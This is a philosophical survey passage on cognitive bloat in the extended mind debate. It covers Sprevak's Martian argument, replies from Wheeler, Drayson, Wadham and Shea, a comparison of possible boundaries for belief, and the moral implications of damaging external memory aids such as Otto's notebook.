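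In *All the (many, many) things we know* (2014), Bjerring and Pedersen arrive at a similar explosion by combining the extended mind with reliabilism, roughly the theory that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. Together, the two theories imply that ordinary people can easily become omniscient within limits, for instance by knowing everything in a dependable reference book. Bjerring and Pedersen suggest that the concepts of belief and knowledge each split in two, and that we should accept both versions. Greta could then have believed the address in one sense and not in the other. This removes the contradiction, but it divides a notion that Clark and Chalmers wanted to make more unified and more useful in explanation by using "belief" more widely.

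### Sprevak's Martians

Ludwig's explosion depends on people's habits with their phones. The philosopher Mark Sprevak argued in 2009 that functionalism leads to bloat even without such habits. He relied on two functionalist principles. One is that an organism that is similar enough to us overall is a cognitive agent. The other is that any process that uses representations and suitably guides such an agent's action is one of its cognitive processes.

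The principles are meant to allow for minds very different from ours. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler 2010) quotes Sprevak's description of a Martian with green slime instead of neurons. Its pains may fade at a different rate from ours, and it may learn and react at different speeds, but most people would agree it could still have a mind. Philosophers call this the Martian intuition. To respect it, a functionalist has to describe beliefs and other mental states fairly coarsely.

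With the parity principle added, the argument goes like this:

1. A Martian stores information as ink marks inside its head. It makes new marks when it learns something and consults them when it needs to. It is enough like us to be a cognitive agent, and the marks guide what it does, so they are its beliefs.
2. Some of the Martian's records are built in. It has had them since birth and has never consulted them, but they could guide its action in the same way. So they are beliefs too.
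3. If a store inside the head holds beliefs, a store outside the head that works in the same way also holds beliefs.
4. A library works for its users as the built-in records work for the Martian. So the users already believe what is in books they have never opened.

Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, quotes an even stranger example from Sprevak, who imagines that his computer has a program that can work out Mayan calendar dates for the next 5,000 years. He has never run it and doesn't know it is there. A Martian could have the same program in its head as an accidental product of its genes, and might never use it either. If the Martian's program is one of its mental processes, then by parity the program on Sprevak's computer is one of his.

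Clark and Chalmers would answer that nobody relies on an unread library book as Otto relies on his notebook. Sprevak thinks their trust and access conditions can't block the argument, because parity rules out holding outside stores to a standard that inner ones needn't meet. He gives examples of inner cognitive processes that fail the conditions. People seldom use the resources behind their most creative work, they can't directly access the information their visual system has about the position of their eyes, and they don't automatically accept what they imagine.

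He also has examples about belief in particular, which Wadham explains in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*. One creature quickly checks whether each thing it recalls is plausible, so it doesn't endorse anything automatically. Another finds its beliefs hard to access. Wadham adds a Martian whose stored information is neither reliably available nor often used. It seems all three could still have beliefs.

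Sprevak concludes that Clark and Chalmers can't stop at a moderate version of their view. If functionalists describe mental states coarsely enough to include Martians, they also have to count the contents of a library's unread books as a person's beliefs, and any description fine enough to exclude the library excludes the notebook too. He finds it so implausible that people believe what is in books they haven't read that he counts this against functionalism itself, and he suggests that there may be no systematic theory of what makes some systems mental.

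### Moving a program into a Martian's head

Wheeler thinks Sprevak relies on more than the Martian intuition. In his argument about the calendar, Sprevak starts with a program that nobody would count as part of a mind, moves it into a Martian's head, and then treats it as cognitive, although only its location has changed. The Martian intuition is that a creature made of different materials could have a mind. It doesn't follow that everything in the creature's head is mental. According to the parity principle, location makes no difference, so a program that isn't cognitive on a desk doesn't become cognitive when it is moved into a head.

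Drayson agrees, pointing out that human brains also regulate breathing and digestion. She adds that our verdict about the Martian probably depends on how well the program fits in with the rest of the Martian's thinking. If the Martian could use the dates to make plans or tell stories, we would be more willing to call the program part of its mind. But then the program would no longer work like the one on Sprevak's computer, so parity wouldn't apply.

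Her point works even better for the library. Ludwig's example is a book about rural communities in Papua New Guinea that Otto's library has just bought. Suppose a Martian was born with the same text in its head. If it answers questions about those communities at once, and objects when somebody gets them wrong, we will probably say that it had these beliefs all along. But to match Otto's use of the library, the Martian would have to realise that it didn't know the answer, spend half an hour finding the right text, and then read it. Most people would say that this Martian had found something out, so it is no longer obvious that it already believed what it read.

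Wheeler admits a difficulty in a note. If we think about the computer first, it seems natural to say that the program isn't part of a mind, wherever it is. If we think about the Martian first, it may seem just as natural to count the program as part of its mind, even if it never runs. The parity principle doesn't settle which verdict to carry over to the other case, for the same reason that Coleman could turn the principle around. Wheeler proposes to settle it with a theory of cognition that doesn't mention location. He shows that Sprevak hasn't forced anyone to count unread books as part of the mind, but without such a theory he can't show that they aren't part of it.

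### Removing one feature at a time

Wadham thinks Clark and Sprevak share a different mistake. Clark relies on common-sense functionalism, which takes the roles of mental states from ordinary assumptions about the mind, such as that beliefs usually respond to evidence and guide action. When an opponent names a difference between Otto and Inga, Clark imagines a creature that differs from us only in that respect. The creature still seems to have beliefs, so he concludes that the difference doesn't matter. Sprevak uses the same method on each feature that separates Otto from more absurd cases.

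Wadham uses this method to argue that a drumstick is a pen. If someone objects that a drumstick can't write, he replies that a pen without ink can't either. If someone objects that it doesn't look like a pen, he replies that some pens don't either. He could keep answering objections this way, but the drumstick still wouldn't be a pen, because a pen can lack any one of the typical features of pens but not nearly all of them.

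Belief may work the same way. Wadham borrows a case from David Lewis in which a determined deceiver always acts as if he had different mental states from the ones he has. The deceiver still has beliefs, although they don't guide his actions in the usual way. But it doesn't follow that something could be a belief if it also didn't respond to evidence and lacked the other usual causes and effects.

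This is the best reply to Sprevak, because it accepts what he says about each Martian and still blocks the conclusion. An unread library book is unlike a typical belief in almost every way. Sprevak could try to save the argument with a Martian that matches the library's users in everything but location. But that Martian's records would also be unlike typical beliefs in almost every way, so nobody would have to agree that they were beliefs.

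This reply creates a serious problem for Clark. If each of his conditions is necessary on its own, Sprevak's Martians are counterexamples. If only some combination of features is necessary, Clark's opponents can say the same about the features that Otto's notebook lacks. Otto has to read his entries, they don't update themselves, and he would lose access to them all if he went blind. Clark has argued that differences like these don't matter individually, but he hasn't shown that they don't matter together, and Wadham doesn't claim to have shown that they do. Common sense provides no rule for how many typical features a belief can lack, so it remains unsettled whether Otto's entries count as beliefs.

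### Processes, beliefs and human states

One of Drayson's two further replies is that Sprevak misreads the trust and access conditions as tests for cognition in general. Clark and Chalmers meant them only as features of standing beliefs, she says, so it doesn't matter that imagination and vision lack them. This answers Sprevak's examples about creativity, eye position and imagination, but not the Martians whose beliefs are hard to access or carefully checked. Wadham's reply is needed for those.

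Her other reply is that Sprevak's objection applies to only one of Clark and Chalmers's two arguments. The argument about Tetris concerns how cognitive science would best explain what the players do. It doesn't require a theory that covers Martians, because a functionalist can take the roles of mental states from human psychology. The argument about Otto concerns belief as people ordinarily understand it, and that notion seems to include Martians. Drayson adds that the parity principle doesn't depend on functionalism, because it doesn't define any mental state. It is only a rule for treating something as cognitive if it plays a certain role and there is no good reason not to. So there could still be extended processes even if Sprevak refuted functionalism.

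This fits the effect of bloat on the two claims, which is mild for processes and severe for beliefs. But people who appeal to human psychology to avoid the argument about Martians must also accept psychologists' findings about human memory, which Rupert uses to argue that notebooks work differently. In the museum case, Clark and Chalmers were defending the claim about belief, which Drayson leaves vulnerable.

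Shea also tries to protect functionalism about belief. In *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians*, he separates what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a belief. A theory of human belief can include its relations to other human states, such as consciousness and deliberate judgement. Martians can have different states, related to one another in different ways. The lines in a human notebook may not have the right relations to other human states to count as human beliefs, and they have no relations to Martian states. So we can accept that Martians have minds without accepting that notebooks or libraries contain beliefs.

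Shea's proposal explains why stories about Martians seem to prove so much. The stories show that a mind could work with ink marks, and we then assume that ink marks would do the same job in a mind like ours. But a defender of Otto might answer that Otto is a little like a Martian himself. His notebook entries have stable relations to his wishes, plans and actions, even if these aren't the usual human relations. To exclude him, Shea would need to say which relations human belief requires, and whether a person with an unusual psychology can have beliefs without them. The proposal also has the odd consequence that Inga and a Martian who both expect rain would strictly be in different kinds of state. Shea could reply that the two states are similar enough to share a name for everyday purposes.

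### Where to stop

Rowlands and Clark have both tried to limit the mind by asking what a process is for. Clark's example is rain beating on the window while he writes. The rhythm may help pace his thoughts, but he says the rain isn't part of his thinking, because it doesn't belong to any system that evolved or that people maintain to support better thinking. Gestures can belong to such a system. Allen-Hermanson objects that this still lets in too much, since other things also form loops that drive thought. George Orwell wrote of a man who drinks because he feels he is a failure and then fails more because he drinks, but nobody thinks the man's bottles are part of his mind.

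The bottles aren't a very good counterexample, because the man doesn't drink in order to think better. More seriously, the limit doesn't help where bloat is worst. It excludes the rain but not guidebooks or Wikipedia, because people write and maintain those so that others can find things out.

The next table compares seven other places to stop. It shows who would have believed the museum's address before retrieving it:

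| Stopping point | Who already believed the address | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Skin and skull | Inga | Someone has to explain why location matters |
| Underived content | Inga, and possibly Sonia | It excludes the Martian that reads stored text, but not another person's memory |
| Membership of a persisting, integrated system | Inga, and arguably Otto | It is unclear how lasting and integrated a part must be |
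| Past endorsement | Inga and Otto | Edits that Laura has forgotten determine what she believes |
| Trust and access | Inga and Otto, and anyone who uses another store as Otto uses his notebook | A person with a phone may have millions of beliefs |
| Degrees of integration | Inga most clearly, then Otto, with the others depending on how they use their stores | There is no definite answer about Otto |
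| Occurrent thought only | Nobody | Inga has no beliefs about anything she isn't thinking of |

Skin and skull make the clearest boundary, but it would exclude the circuit outside Diva's head that lets her do division. Adams and Aizawa expect the mind to stay inside because they think processes as distinctive as thinking should depend on equally distinctive physical processes, which in humans only neurons seem to provide. Wheeler replies that a distinctive function needn't have only one physical basis. Vertebrates and fruit flies both have enzymes that break down alcohol, but the enzymes differ in structure and use different chemical reactions. This refutes the general rule, but Adams and Aizawa can still conjecture that human thinking happens to have only one physical basis.

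The underived-content condition excludes words on paper but, unexpectedly, not what Sonia's husband remembers, because his memories have underived content just as Inga's do. Anyone who wants to deny that his memories are also Sonia's beliefs needs a further reason, such as his being a separate agent with his own aims.

Rupert limits cognition to what belongs to a persisting, integrated cognitive system. This excludes the guidebook Greta has just bought. Rupert means it to exclude Otto's notebook too, but Otto has long used his notebook for almost everything he does. Clark tests the limit with a creature called Metamento, which can detach parts of its brain and put them back. Clark and Chalmers had similarly imagined plugging an extra short-term memory module into a person's brain, and they thought it would be part of the person's thinking while it was plugged in. These cases suggest that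 persistence isn't strictly necessary, though Wadham would point out that removable brain parts are typical in other respects.

Gertler gives bloat as one reason to limit the mind to occurrent thought. If admitting standing beliefs leads to admitting notebooks, and then things we should be very reluctant to count as part of the mind, it may be better not to admit standing beliefs. Excluding them removes the whole problem, including Laura's millions of beliefs. But most people are more certain that Inga knew where the museum was than of any theory about notebooks.

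Of these options, only past endorsement clearly admits Otto's notebook and excludes a phone that Walter relies on just as heavily. But past endorsement makes no difference to how either of them now gets the address. Anyone who drops this condition and still holds that Otto believed the address should be prepared to credit Walter with many beliefs on the same grounds. Heersmink and Sutton avoid this choice by treating integration as a matter of degree and drawing no line, but Clark and Chalmers then lose the claim that Otto believed the address.

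### Credit for knowing and harm to the person

Who gets credit for knowing depends on whether Walter's phone is part of his mind. Many philosophers think that a person knows something only if she reaches the truth through her own cognitive abilities and so deserves credit for reaching it. If the phone is part of Walter's mind, the right answer comes from his own abilities. If it is a tool, much of the credit belongs to the people who built the search engine and wrote the page.

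In *What 'Extended Me' knows* (2015), Clark answers the extended knowledge dilemma by arguing that the brain does much of the necessary checking without a person's awareness. That could explain why Otto deserves some credit when he reads his notebook. It doesn't explain how Laura could deserve credit for figures she has never seen, because neither she nor her brain has done anything about them yet. She seems to start deserving credit for knowing Guadalajara's population when she looks it up, so her credit seems to depend more on that process than on any belief she had beforehand.

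Clark and Chalmers think that the information in the notebook is a central part of Otto's identity, and that Otto is best regarded as a system made up of a body and its outside resources. They conclude that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. Carter and Palermos (2016), in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, ask whether compromising someone's computer is a personal assault. Kuhn and Chalmers, in *What is Extended Mind?*, discuss the possible moral consequences of taking away someone's phone. But Carter (2025), in *Relational equality for extended minds*, is surprised that philosophers have written so little about what the extended mind thesis would mean for ethics and politics, given how much they have written about whether it is true.

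Drayson and Clark, in *Augmentation, agency, and the spreading of the mental state*, suggest that the extended view may have more significant ethical implications than the embedded view, including for rehabilitation and for how we understand cognitive impairment. For example, if Otto's notebook is part of his memory, giving him one might count as restoring some of his memory, not just helping him manage without it.

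But the embedded view can explain much of the harm. Stealing Otto's notebook would seriously wrong him even if the notebook were only a tool, just as stealing a wheelchair would seriously wrong its owner without injuring her legs. The two views differ over whether the theft also injures Otto himself, which might matter to a court deciding how to classify it.

Cognitive bloat makes it hard to explain the harm of destroying Otto's notebook by appeal to his beliefs alone. If everything Laura could easily look up were among her beliefs, a vandal who changed one population figure on Wikipedia would be altering her mind, and the minds of countless others who never look at the page. That is much less serious than destroying Otto's notebook, and the obvious reason is that Otto depends far more on his notebook than Laura does on the figure. Greta could replace a stolen guidebook at the nearest bookshop,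 but Otto couldn't buy another copy of his notes.
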